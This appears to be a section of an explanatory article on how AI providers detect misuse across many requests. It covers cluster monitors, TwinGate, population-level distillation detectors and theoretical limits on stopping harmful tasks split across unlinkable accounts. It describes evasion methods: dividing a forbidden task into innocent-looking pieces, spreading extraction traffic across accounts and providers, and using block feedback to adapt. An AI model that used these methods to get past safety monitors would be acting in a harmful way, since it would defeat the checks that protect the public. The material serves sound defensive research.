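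When Anthropic published Clio, it did not ban accounts automatically based on the system's clusters alone, and people made the final decision. Human review protects innocent users who end up in a suspicious cluster, but it takes time. A nightly batch could interrupt a month-long search for weaknesses in the safeguards, but a hacking campaign might finish before anyone looks. Clio also cannot find a rare act of misuse that forms no pattern across conversations.

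In the study by Sabolić and colleagues, a live defence modelled on Clio also reduced AISI's unmodified search to 0%. It compared requests by their text, by a summary and by a guard model's internal representation, and added a request to a cluster if any one of these matched.

### Learning which requests belong together

General-purpose embeddings put requests together when their topics are similar, but the parts of a divided task may have little in common. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, trained an encoder to group requests by harmful purpose instead. Their dataset contained 8,681 harmful goals, each divided into parts by several language models, and they used about 80% of these goals for training. For a harmful request *i* with embedding *z*ᵢ, the training minimises

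*L*ᵢ = −(1/|*P*(*i*)|) Σₚ log [ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₚ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ / *T*) ].

Here *P*(*i*) is the set of other requests with the same harmful goal as request *i*, *p* runs over that set, *j* runs over everything else in the training batch, including benign requests, and *T* controls how strongly the closest matches count. The loss falls when *z*ᵢ is near requests that share its goal and far from the rest. Benign requests appear only in the denominator, so training pushes harmful requests away from them without pulling benign requests together. When Sun and colleagues also clustered the benign requests, performance collapsed.

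TwinGate uses this encoder alongside an ordinary one:

1. If the ordinary encoder finds that a new request has nearly the same meaning as an earlier one, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision. This keeps popular harmless questions from triggering alarms.
2. Otherwise, the trained encoder looks for the earlier request closest in purpose. TwinGate blocks the new request if their similarity exceeds a threshold.

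TwinGate's judgement about harm is built into its training, and no second model reads the grouped requests. This makes it fast, but nothing corrects the encoder if it connects two innocent requests. The rule about repeats would also miss someone who keeps sending an allowed request until the model happens to answer it.

In tests without any account information, TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of harmful tasks and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of benign requests. A monitor that read a fixed window of recent traffic wrongly flagged more than 10%. In one test, TwinGate first blocked a task at part 2.65 on average, so the attacker had usually received one or two answers by then. TwinGate's rates are not directly comparable with those of Brown's monitor, which are based on the number of refused conversations.

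TwinGate did better in a live attack than on the prepared test set. An automated attack succeeded 99% of the time without a defence, 9% of the time against TwinGate, and at most 18% of the time when it adapted with full knowledge of TwinGate's design. Sun and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the attacker's failed attempts, which stay in the database and give TwinGate more requests to match with later ones.

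The image detectors also looked strong in their developers' tests before adaptive attacks defeated them, so the 18% needs confirmation from other researchers.

TwinGate compares each request with everything it has stored, an approach that Brown and colleagues considered too computationally demanding. Graphics processors make this feasible, but one with 40 gigabytes of memory held only six million requests before responses slowed sharply. At the test's rate of 1,000 requests a second, that many arrive in 100 minutes.

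Sun and colleagues fit more history into the database by merging similar old requests into one representative and discarding the entries that have gone longest without a match. Detection remained good when the database could hold a quarter as many entries as there were requests, but dropped noticeably at 15%. At a quarter, one processor could cover six to seven hours of requests at the same rate. Covering a month-long campaign would require far more storage or much heavier merging.

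Privacy promises can also limit the history. Anthropic says that some attacks "only become visible across multiple requests", and gives this as a reason to look for patterns of misuse on its most capable models. But some business customers require Anthropic to retain none of their data. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's solution, which is to store the data for misuse detection in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the system entered public beta in November 2026. The system could reveal a campaign within one company's traffic, such as one run by someone using stolen credentials. Connecting that campaign to accounts at another company would be harder, unless the provider can compare something less revealing than the conversations, such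 as cluster centroids.

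## Finding accounts that extract a model together

Brown's monitor reviews a cluster only after the cluster has accumulated enough suspicious requests. A distillation campaign may never send any, because a company can copy a model's skill at mathematics or programming by asking ordinary questions on those subjects. The provider can still look for signs that the accounts asking the questions are connected.

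### Campaigns that providers have reported

Anthropic attributed the 16 million exchanges it disclosed in February 2026 to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The prompts differed from normal use in volume, structure and focus. The accounts linked to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic used internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies to work out who was behind each campaign. It found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

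Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes later campaigns. The largest, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, produced more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Every request included the same added instruction, and Khilar writes that this text linked the accounts. Anthropic also looks for metadata typical of proxy services, which resell access through their own accounts, and runs classifiers built to recognise extraction.

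Anthropic's figures show how much the traffic per account can vary:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 in total |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | Up to 860 a day |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 a day |
| Moonshot, 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 a day |

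A limit on each account's volume could have caught the Alibaba accounts, but plenty of honest users send more than six requests a day.

In one case in the September report, an unnamed lab sent more than 12,000 test requests for Claude's internal reasoning. Anthropic's safeguards rejected most of them, and the lab then used what had worked in a larger campaign. A detector that counts refusals would have had its best chance of catching the lab during the test phase.

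Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that sought Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised it in real time, but the report gives neither the number of accounts nor the signal that revealed them.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the companies spread their traffic over several providers and access routes to avoid detection at any single point. One provider's monitor may therefore cover only part of a campaign.

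Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, as Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). The Chinese embassy called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The three companies accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Alibaba did not immediately respond to the later accusation, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The US agencies also call distillation a legitimate and useful research technique. They object to unauthorised access, which a detector can't identify from the questions alone.

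Belonging to the same proxy service is also not enough to tie accounts to one campaign. Students, professors, developers and hobbyists in China pay for the same kind of access, according to Lawfare. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

### Testing each account separately

Early detectors of model extraction examined one account at a time. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues published a well-known example, PRADA, in 2019 and tested it on image classifiers. For each new query, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest earlier query from the same account that the classifier put in the same class. The researchers found that these distances roughly follow a bell curve for ordinary users. The extraction attacks of the time generated artificial queries from earlier ones, which distorted the curve.

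PRADA measures the distortion with the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

*W* = (Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *d*₍ᵢ₎)² / Σᵢ (*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)²,

where *d*₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest distance, *d̄* is the average distance, and the *a*ᵢ are fixed weights calculated for a bell curve. *W* is close to 1 when the distances fit the curve, and PRADA raises an alarm when it falls below a threshold. Juuti and colleagues reported that PRADA detected every extraction attack known at the time without a false alarm.

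PRADA needs a reasonably long history from each account, which a campaign spread over thousands of accounts may never provide. Khilar simulated a campaign in which every account had the same volume as a typical user, and Khilar's own per-account test detected it in at most 1% of weeks. Any per-account detector has the same difficulty if each account looks ordinary.

### How a population-level monitor works

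Each week, Khilar's monitor looks for accounts that are unusual as a group. It uses only their queries, on the assumption that payment and network data have failed to link them.

It begins by giving each account a topic fingerprint. An embedding model φ turns the account's *k*-th query *x*ₖ into a vector, and the monitor computes

ρₐ(ω) = Σₖ exp(−i ω · φ(*x*ₖ))

for several hundred random directions ω, where i is the square root of −1. Each term is an arrow of length 1 whose angle depends on where the query lies along ω. Arrows from queries on the same topic point in similar directions and add up, while arrows from scattered queries mostly cancel out. Thirty closely related queries can give a total length near 30, compared with about 5 for thirty unrelated ones.

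The next step compares the fingerprint with normal traffic:

*y*ₐ = *V*^(−1/2) (ρₐ − *n*ₐ μ) / √*n*ₐ.

Here *n*ₐ is the account's number of queries, and μ and *V* are the mean and covariance of a single query's contribution over the previous four weeks. This correction prevents an account from standing out just because it asks about something popular. Using recent weeks adjusts for gradual changes in what people ask.

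The monitor then looks for accounts that deviate from normal traffic in the same direction. It subtracts the week's average from every *y*ₐ to get ỹₐ, and builds a table of similarities:

*R*ₐᵦ = (ỹₐ · ỹᵦ) / (‖ỹₐ‖ ‖ỹᵦ‖) for two different accounts, and *R*ₐₐ = 0.

The leading eigenvector of this table gives each account a weight, with large weights for accounts that resemble one another. The monitor's candidate group is the smallest set of accounts that carries half the total weight.

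Khilar calls the table "hollowed" because its diagonal is zero. A simplified example, which skips subtracting the average, shows why this matters. A chemistry student's account has the vector (10, 0), and two cooperating accounts have (0, 2) and (0, 3). In a table of plain products, the student alone produces an eigenvalue of 100 and the pair produces 4 + 9 = 13, so the monitor selects the student. In the hollowed table, the student's similarity to both other accounts is 0 and the pair's similarity to each other is 1, so the monitor selects the pair.

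The monitor scores the selected group *G* by

*T* = ln *S*_coarse(*G*) − ln *S*_fine(*G*),

where *S* measures how tightly the group's queries cluster compared with independent ones. The coarse version captures broad topics and the fine version captures near-duplicates. A group that shares a topic without repeating itself gets a high score.

Khilar chose this score expecting distillers to remove duplicate prompts and ordinary groups to paste the same text often, but experiments contradicted this. In one comparison, the monitor detected campaigns of human-written mathematics questions in 94% of weeks and campaigns of machine-generated ones in 79%. It therefore detects a group that has moved to a topic uncommon in ordinary traffic, whatever the group's purpose.

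### Setting thresholds from whole weeks

The alarm threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores from past weeks. Khilar keeps each of those weeks intact because shuffling accounts or queries between weeks would break up the groups that ordinary users form. In a simulation with many such groups, thresholds based on shuffled accounts caused false alarms in 31% of benign periods for one test and 100% for another. Thresholds based on whole periods reduced the rate to 0.6%.

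Thresholds also go out of date. Khilar set thresholds once on early weeks of real traffic, aiming for a 1% false alarm rate, but they raised false alarms in 12% of later tests. Updating the thresholds is also risky because the history may already contain a campaign. Contaminated history cut the hollowed monitor's detection rate from 98% to 32%. Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of older data alongside the rolling history and checking whether the thresholds drift.

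### Results on unseen weeks

The traffic came from WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT, and Khilar treated each anonymised internet address as an account. The simulated campaigns used 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week. Khilar developed the monitor on 24 weeks of data, then froze its design and ran it once on 17 later weeks.

The table compares three versions of the monitor. The third examines up to 20 candidate groups and keeps the highest score.

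| Version | Benign samples flagged | Plain campaigns caught | Disguised campaigns caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without hollowing | 1.8% | 86% | 0% |
| Hollowed | 1.9% | 100% | 57% |
| Hollowed, up to 20 groups | 1.9% | 97% | 0% |

The hollowed version does better on disguised campaigns because it compares the directions in which accounts deviate and ignores how far they deviate. Its detection rate for them ranged from 50% to 57% across three simulated campaigns. The rate rose to 89% with a second embedding model, and to 96% when the monitor examined a whole week's accounts together instead of a sample.

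On the development weeks, the version without hollowing caught 21% of disguised campaigns, and the version with up to 20 groups caught 36–42%. Both caught none on the unseen weeks, so a provider should not judge a monitor by the data its designer used to build it.

The false-positive rates are per sample of a week's traffic, and samples from the same week are not independent. On the development weeks, the hollowed monitor raised no false alarms in 960 samples. If all the samples were independent, the true rate would be below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But the samples came from only 24 weeks, and treating each week as one observation raises the upper limit to 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 12%.

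Part of the monitor's advantage is that its threshold stays valid from week to week. A simpler test, which looks for a shift in the traffic as a whole, was slightly better at ranking weeks with a campaign above weeks without one (an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the monitor without hollowing). But when both were set to flag 1% of benign samples, the simpler test flagged 4.1% and the monitor without hollowing flagged 0.7%.

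### What the attacker gains

To measure how useful a campaign's answers would be, Khilar trained a small language model on them and tested it on school mathematics problems. The model solved 3.5% of the problems before this training. Training on the answers from a plain campaign of 3,000 queries raised its score by 10.4 percentage points. The best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4 points, 42% as much.

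The comparison uses one small model, one subject and two training runs, and 4.4 points is about 18 of the 400 test problems. The result also depends on what the model can already do. A different model that already had the skill gained 9.8 points from 100 prompts and no more from 900, and disguising the campaign did not measurably reduce its gain. The companies in Anthropic's reports already had capable models, so evading detection may have reduced their gains much less than Khilar's main experiment suggests.

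Detection can also come too late to prevent much of the gain. The typical plain campaign triggered an alarm in its first week, but by the end of that week it had sent enough queries to add about 8.8 points.

### When ordinary users behave like a campaign

Khilar calls the tendency of ordinary users to form similar groups "benign coordination" and derives a limit it places on any test's performance. Let *π* be the chance that an ordinary week contains an innocent group whose queries follow exactly the same statistical pattern as the campaign's. Let *β* be the detection rate and *α* the highest false-positive rate the provider will accept, both measured as fractions of weeks.

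1. A week with the campaign is statistically identical to an innocent week with the matching group, so the test raises an alarm with probability *β* in either case.
2. A share π of innocent weeks contain the matching group, and alarms in those weeks alone give a false-positive rate of π*β*.
3. This cannot exceed *α*, so π*β* ≤ *α* and therefore

*β* ≤ *α*/π.

If *α* is 1% and a matching group appears in one week out of five, no test based on queries alone can catch the campaign more than 5% of the time. If a matching group appears every week, the limit is 1%, which a random alarm could also achieve. The limit disappears only when matching groups are rare enough that *π* is at most *α*.

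This can easily happen with honest benchmarking, for example when a customer compares models by sending a standard set of mathematics questions from several accounts. In the development weeks, such tests from three or ten accounts triggered the version without hollowing in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as distillation did. In the unseen weeks, the hollowed version flagged benchmarking from ten accounts every time and from three accounts 34% of the time.

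The low false-positive rates in the table come from consumer conversations, where coordinated benchmarking is probably rare. On a service for software developers, it might happen every week. The provider would then need either information from outside the queries, such as a customer's notice of a planned test, or people to review the extra alarms.

Khilar did not test campaigns made up of real customers' requests, such as those Anthropic attributes to Moonshot and DeepSeek, and expects them to be the hardest case.

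A provider can measure how coordinated its own users are. Khilar divides the largest eigenvalue of the hollowed table by its value after the queries are shuffled among accounts. A ratio of 1 would mean no more coordination than chance. The ratio was 1.14 on the development weeks and 2.22 on the unseen ones, so a single measurement may soon be out of date.

### How many weeks detection takes

When a campaign differs even slightly from ordinary traffic, evidence can build up over time. The theory is Wald's, as in the scan detector TRW, with a week's score in place of a connection attempt. If *P*₁ and *P*₀ are the distributions of the weekly score *s* with and without a campaign, one week provides on average

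*D* = Σₛ *P*₁(*s*) ln(*P*₁(*s*)/*P*₀(*s*))

units of evidence. The best possible test then needs about

*N* = ln(1/*α*) / *D*

weeks. At *α* = 1%, ln(1/*α*) is 4.6. If *D* is 0.5 per week, detection takes 4.6/0.5 = 9.2 weeks on average. Halving *D* doubles the wait to about 18 weeks. The Alibaba campaign, as Anthropic measured it, lasted about 13 weeks, so even a nine-week wait would let an attacker collect much of what they wanted.

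The hollowed monitor's results allow a rough estimate for disguised campaigns. If a test uses only whether the weekly alarm sounded, which has a probability of 57% during a campaign and 1.9% otherwise, *D* is about 1.6 and *N* is about three weeks. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the weeks are independent and that the provider knows both probabilities in advance.

Checking every week also gives false alarms more chances to occur. At a false alarm rate of 1.9% a week, and if weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 16 weeks is 1 − 0.981¹⁶, or 26%. Khilar found a rate of about a quarter on the unseen weeks.

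A conformal test martingale avoids this build-up. It keeps a running total that behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. The total starts at 1, and each week the monitor multiplies it by a factor that averages at most 1 when there is no campaign. The alarm sounds if the total reaches 1/*α* = 100. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times the starting money, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1% however long the monitor runs.

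The protection makes detection slower. With 320 past samples for comparison, one week can multiply the total by at most about 9.4. The total can reach at most about 88 in two weeks, so even an obvious campaign needs at least three weeks to reach 100. Khilar did not measure how long this method takes with the hollowed monitor.

### Finding a few accounts among many

In these experiments, the campaign made up 14–50% of the accounts in each sample. On a service with 100,000 accounts, a campaign of 50 accounts would make up only 0.05%. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms near the target.

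As the population grew and the campaign's share of it fell from 20% to 0.5%, the detection rate of the version without hollowing dropped from 100% to zero. The monitor was failing to select the right accounts, since the campaign's true members still exceeded the threshold at every population size when Khilar scored them as a group.

Searching up to 20 groups largely solved the selection problem. This found 93–100% of plain campaigns in populations of up to 10,000 accounts, but only with thresholds set on the test data, which a provider cannot do. With thresholds set from past data, the lowest false-positive rate was 5%. Khilar also built these populations from accounts active in different weeks, which probably removed much of the coordination that would occur on a real service.

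Even a correct alarm flags only some of a campaign's accounts. On the development weeks, 94–100% of the accounts flagged by the version without hollowing belonged to the campaign, but they made up only 12–31% of its members. The flagged accounts give an investigator a useful starting point, but banning them would leave most of the campaign running.

The similarity table is more useful when a provider already knows some of a campaign's accounts. In populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, Khilar started with 30% of the campaign and added the 50 most similar accounts. This recovered 96–100% of the campaign, although the test assumed the investigator knew its size. A provider that has linked a few accounts through a shared payment card could use the same method to decide which other accounts to investigate or ask for proof of identity.

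## When attempts cannot be linked to one attacker

A provider can link accounts by payment card or by several other details, but using any of them requires it to collect or keep information about all its users, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

### Signals that link accounts

| Signal | What it can connect | Cost in privacy | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Accounts that use the same card or bank account | Ties conversations to a legal name | One company card may pay for hundreds of employees, and a reseller pays for all its customers |
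| Network | Accounts that use the same internet address | Reveals a rough location, and often an employer or school | Offices, universities and mobile networks put many people behind one address |
| Device | Accounts with the same browser settings, hardware or software | Follows people between accounts that they keep separate for good reasons | A company's identical laptops look alike, and so do programs built on the same software library |
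| Timing | Accounts that are active together or at regular intervals | Reveals when people work and sleep | Classes, work shifts and scheduled jobs also start together |
| Content | Accounts that send similar requests or share a template | Requires the provider to store and compare private conversations | Students share homework questions, and an application may add the same text to every request |

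Requests from different people may look harmful together if they are linked by mistake, even though each is harmless. When one attacker's requests are not linked, they remain split across several histories that each look normal.

Mistaken links add up quickly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts. A service with 100,000 accounts has about five billion pairs. If one in a million unrelated pairs shares a signal by chance, the service gets 5,000 false links. Requiring a second signal, shared by one in a thousand unrelated pairs, would reduce that to five if the signals were independent. They often aren't, since colleagues may share an office address, a company card, a laptop model and working hours.

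A provider can reduce some of these privacy losses. It can check whether two accounts use the same card by comparing codes computed from the card numbers with a secret key, so it doesn't need to keep the numbers themselves. It can also delete network and timing records after a few weeks, although that limits how far back an investigation can go.

When an application serves thousands of people through one developer account, the provider sees a single customer. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes user profiles, which hold metadata about a developer's customers but no prompts or answers. These profiles could help separate one abusive user from the rest. Anthropic keeps the profiles until the developer deletes them, and they may include people who have never dealt with Anthropic directly.

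### A harmful task in innocent pieces

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun and colleagues studied how well a defence can work when requests cannot be linked to one attacker. They considered the kind of divided task that Brown's monitor is meant to catch. Each request asks for one operation that the task needs but that other people also want for ordinary reasons. The attacker sends the requests through accounts that the service cannot connect, then combines the answers elsewhere.

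The theory assumes a defender who sees every request so far, knows which accounts the linkage signals connect, has unlimited computing power, and knows exactly which operation each request would supply. The only thing the defender does not know is who ends up with the answers.

Suppose a forbidden task takes three operations, and three accounts each request a different one. The accounts may belong to one attacker or to three strangers, and the service's records can be identical in both cases. When they are, any rule based on those records must make the same decisions in both cases. Better embeddings, classifier scores or activations don't solve this, because the service computes them from the same requests.

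How many benign requests a defence blocks depends on how many benign users want the same operations as the attacker. Suppose nine benign requests for an operation arrive alongside the attacker's, and nothing distinguishes the ten. A defence that blocks the attacker's request half the time will also block an average of 4.5 of the nine benign requests.

The attacker needs every operation, so the defender has to withhold only one, preferably the one that the fewest other people want. Let *D* be the number of benign requests for the least popular operation of each task, added up over all tasks, and let *B* be the average number of benign requests that the defence may block. If each account tries once, the lowest possible attack success is

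max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

A defence can reach this limit by making one random decision for the whole campaign. With probability *B*/*D*, it blocks everyone who asks for the chosen operations, and otherwise it blocks nobody.

### When benign customers are recognisable

The limit assumes that benign requests look as though they come from users with as little history as the attacker. If a software company's developers request the same operation every week through an established account, the defence can allow that account and block newcomers. The company has to establish itself only once, so the effort per request falls as it sends more.

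Sun and colleagues compared two extremes using the same benign requests. When the requests for each operation came from one stable group, the defence could stop every single-try attack by denying about 0.8% of benign requests. When every benign user arrived through a fresh account, stopping all of those attacks required denying 17.5%.

They also assigned benign requests to groups at random, in 800 ways. With 1% of these requests denied, a rule that blocks unfamiliar groups let through a median of 80% of attacks, ranging from 36% at the 5th percentile to 91% at the 95th. To predict how well such a rule will work, a provider therefore needs to know how its honest customers' requests are distributed across groups. Business accounts with long histories are close to the favourable extreme, while a free consumer service with many new users is closer to the unfavourable one.

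### What retries do to the limit

Retries raise the limit. Suppose everyone, honest or not, tries up to *R* times and stops at the first answer. Let *d* be the share of benign users who want one of the operations that the defence has chosen to withhold, and let *β* be the share of benign requests that it denies, including retries. The limit follows in three steps:

1. With probability *x*, the defence blocks every attempt to obtain the chosen operations. Otherwise it allows everything, so attack success is 1 − *x*.
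2. For each benign user, it blocks an average of *Rdx* requests. The average number of requests sent is 1 + (*R* − 1)*dx*, because a user who never gets through sends *R* requests instead of one.
3. Dividing the first number by the second gives *β*. Solving for *x* then gives

lowest attack success = max(0, 1 − *β* / (*d*[*R* − (*R* − 1)*β*])).

Sun and colleagues prove that no other policy does better if attack and benign requests remain indistinguishable at every retry.

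Their simplest example has 91 tasks made up of 365 operations, with one benign request for each operation. The defender must withhold one operation per task, so *d* = 91/365 = 0.249. If the defence may deny 1% of benign requests, the lowest possible attack success with one try is

1 − 0.01/0.249 = 96.0%.

With five tries, the term in square brackets is 5 − 4 × 0.01 = 4.96, and the result is

1 − 0.01/(0.249 × 4.96) = 99.2%.

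The table applies the same calculation to other kinds of benign traffic, again with 1% of benign requests denied.

| Benign requests | *d* | 1 try | 2 tries | 5 tries | 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per operation | 0.249 | 96.0% | 98.0% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| Realistic set, fresh accounts | 0.175 | 94.3% | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Realistic set, stable groups | 0.008 | 0% | 37.1% | 74.8% | 92.1% |

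At *d* = 0.249, halving attack success would require the defence to deny about 12% of benign requests if everyone tried once, and about 42% if everyone tried up to five times.

The increase with *R* depends on how the formula counts harm to honest users. The best defence blocks all five attempts, so one unlucky user adds five denials to the total. If the provider instead counts each user who never gets an answer once, and *f* is the share of such users, the limit becomes

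lowest attack success = max(0, 1 − *f*/*d*).

Attack success no longer depends on *R*. With *f* = 1% and *d* = 0.249, it is 96.0% however often people retry. Both counts are reasonable, but evaluators who report the effect of retries have to state which count they use.

### Ten policies under test

Sun and colleagues built programming tasks related to cybersecurity to test real defences, and ran them only in a closed test environment. Of the 491 tasks screened, 262 met all of these conditions: two commercial models refused the complete task, the attacker's own model could not finish it alone, and a commercial model answered the separate requests with answers that worked when combined.

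Language models then wrote benign requests for the same operations, set in ordinary workplaces. The researchers kept a request only if its answer passed the same functional tests as the answer to the attacker's request. For 91 of the tasks, every operation had at least ten such matches, which gave 11,393 benign requests. A further 1.5 million ordinary requests served as background traffic.

A policy could deny at most 1% of the matched benign requests and 0.5% of the background requests. The main comparison uses 21 of the 91 tasks, since the rest were used for training and calibration. A second comparison uses 11 families of tasks held out from every defence. Attack success is the share of tasks for which the attacker obtained every operation with one try per operation, averaged over families.

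| Policy | Attack success, main test | Matched requests denied | Attack success, new families | Matched requests denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier of word patterns | 94.6% | 1.32% | 100% | 0% |
| Harm classifier for single requests | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.32% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Grouping monitor based on Brown's | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
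| Judge with a running summary | 97.6% | 0.64% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Judge with descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Judge with neutral records of past requests | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching to known operations | 93.9% | 1.42% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Exact knowledge of every operation | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

All ten policies either let nearly every attack through or exceeded the 1% limit on denied benign requests. The last policy used the researchers' own answer key, which no provider would have, and tracked operations across all users. When it instead kept a separate record for each linkable group, it denied no benign requests, but attackers with fresh accounts succeeded every time. A hypothetical defence given advance information about who would combine the answers stopped every attack and denied no benign requests.

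Several of the defences recognised the operations well but could not tell an attacker's request from a benign one for the same operation. Across 1,381 threshold settings on the new families, the median policy blocked attack requests only 1.03 times as often as matched benign ones.

A separate simulation measured the value to an attacker of one-bit feedback, meaning whether each attempt was allowed or blocked, across 3,072 combinations of conditions. An attacker who learned from this feedback reached a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one who did not. The defender learns nothing comparable from it, because a block does not reveal whether it stopped an attacker or an honest user.

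### Testing the assumptions

The table is weak evidence against the published defences it includes. The four policies that used a language model as judge used a small one, with two billion parameters, and gave it only the first 400 characters of each request. Every matched benign request began with the same background text, so in all but three of the 2,491 benign requests in the main test, the judge was not given the actual question.

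TwinGate's encoder processed only 64 tokens, or about 4% of a typical request. After Sun and colleagues fixed this, TwinGate still blocked nothing at any setting within the budget. For the judges, they removed the shared text and confirmed that the scores could no longer separate attack requests from benign ones. They did not repeat the full comparison with larger judges, which they had rejected as too expensive. The theoretical limit does not depend on these choices, because it assumes perfect recognition.

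A more important assumption is that honest people want every operation in a forbidden task. The researchers selected tasks for which they could produce at least ten benign matches per operation, and language models wrote the matches, so the figure of 11,393 doesn't measure how often real users make such requests. If a task requires an operation that no honest user wants, *d* is 0 for that task and the defender can block the operation without harming anyone. The defender also benefits when tasks share operations, because blocking one operation can stop several tasks. In one calculation, the harm to honest users from stopping every task fell from 17.5% to 13.4% when 80% of the operations were shared.

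The denial rate also depends on which requests are counted. A policy that denies a quarter of the matched requests may deny only a tiny share of a service's traffic, because matched requests can be rare. In one simulated mixture they made up 0.061% of benign requests, so the policy with exact knowledge denied about 0.016% of benign traffic, or about 1,550 requests a day on a service that receives ten million benign requests daily. Sun and colleagues reject this measure because adding unrelated traffic lowers any policy's denial rate without making it better at separating attackers from honest users. A provider may still accept that many denials to guard against a grave danger, provided it recognises that they would all fall within a group of about 6,100 requests, many of them probably from specialists with good reasons to ask.

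The learning result assumes that the defence stays the same throughout the campaign and keeps no memory of earlier attempts. An aggregate-level defence is meant to remember failed attempts, as TwinGate did in its live test. A simulation with a fixed defence can therefore overstate how much an attacker would learn from one that adapts. However, a defence that adapts to mistaken blocks may also become worse for honest users.

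Finally, the theory assumes that the service cannot link the attacker's accounts. The distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported did leave links between accounts, so a provider should keep looking for them even though a perfect attacker could avoid leaving any.

### Where the analogy with probing stops

Someone who splits a task sends requests that the service would normally allow, and only the combination is harmful. Someone who probes a refusal classifier asks for forbidden things and usually fails. Apart from groups such as security testers, few honest users send dozens of versions of one forbidden request. A detector of probing therefore has fewer innocent users to avoid flagging, so the theory's *d* is probably much smaller.

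Probing attempts also tend to resemble one another more than the pieces of a divided task do, so a monitor that clusters them may work without identifying who owns the accounts. The nine questions about *Harbour* should be refused whether one person sent them or three did. The publisher needs to identify the sender only if it wants to suspend the accounts or find out what else the person has asked.

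Probing is in one respect harder to stop than a divided task. A defender can defeat a divided task by withholding a single operation, but has to block every attempt by a prober who wants one forbidden answer, because the prober needs only one success.

The results on feedback apply to both. Any one-bit answer can help an attacker choose the next request, and the defender gets no confirmation that a block was right. The analogy is closest for distillation. Khilar's limit on detecting distillation uses the same reasoning, but with groups of innocent accounts instead of single benign requests.

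Sun and colleagues conclude that a defence needs either evidence from outside the requests, such as reliable identity or payment links, or a real cost for each new account. They also suggest limiting what an attacker can do with the answers, for example by restricting tools or granting access only for a stated purpose.

### Customers whose data the provider does not keep

An aggregate-level defence also needs a history of requests, and some customers do not allow the provider to keep one. Under Anthropic's older form of zero data retention, the company does not store prompts or answers after responding, but it may keep a session for up to two years if its automated systems flag it. Flagged sessions are likely to include many of a prober's failed attempts, though not the harmless-looking requests around them.

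In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open one in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log records each access. Thirty days would cover a month-long search for a classifier's weaknesses, but less than half of the Alibaba campaign.

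Banks, law firms and other regulated businesses found it difficult to use models under this rule. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers on its alternative, the system of customer-held storage called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, the November beta works as follows:

1. The customer's prompts and Claude's answers go to storage in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys.
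2. Automated systems analyse the stored conversations for patterns of misuse across requests.
3. When they find one, they create a "Safety Case", a report that contains neither prompts nor answers.
4. The customer's security team retrieves the report and investigates.

Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's staff can read the conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of the service, the cloud company runs the safeguards itself, and the data never leaves its environment.

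Anthropic says the systems examine a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. This design is well suited to detecting stolen credentials. A company's employees and software are a recognisable, recurring group, so someone who takes over one of their accounts may stand out from the account's past activity. The company also knows who should be using the account and can ask them.

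EFS offers less protection if the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the report goes to that customer. The beta is only weeks old, so it is too early to judge how many campaigns it will catch.

Moving the data does not satisfy everyone who wanted no copy. Before the launch, Popular AI (2026) argued in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that giving a company control over a compulsory copy is different from keeping no copy. A stored conversation can leak or become evidence in a lawsuit wherever the company keeps it. But a defence that compares requests over several weeks must keep something from each one, even if only an embedding or a count.

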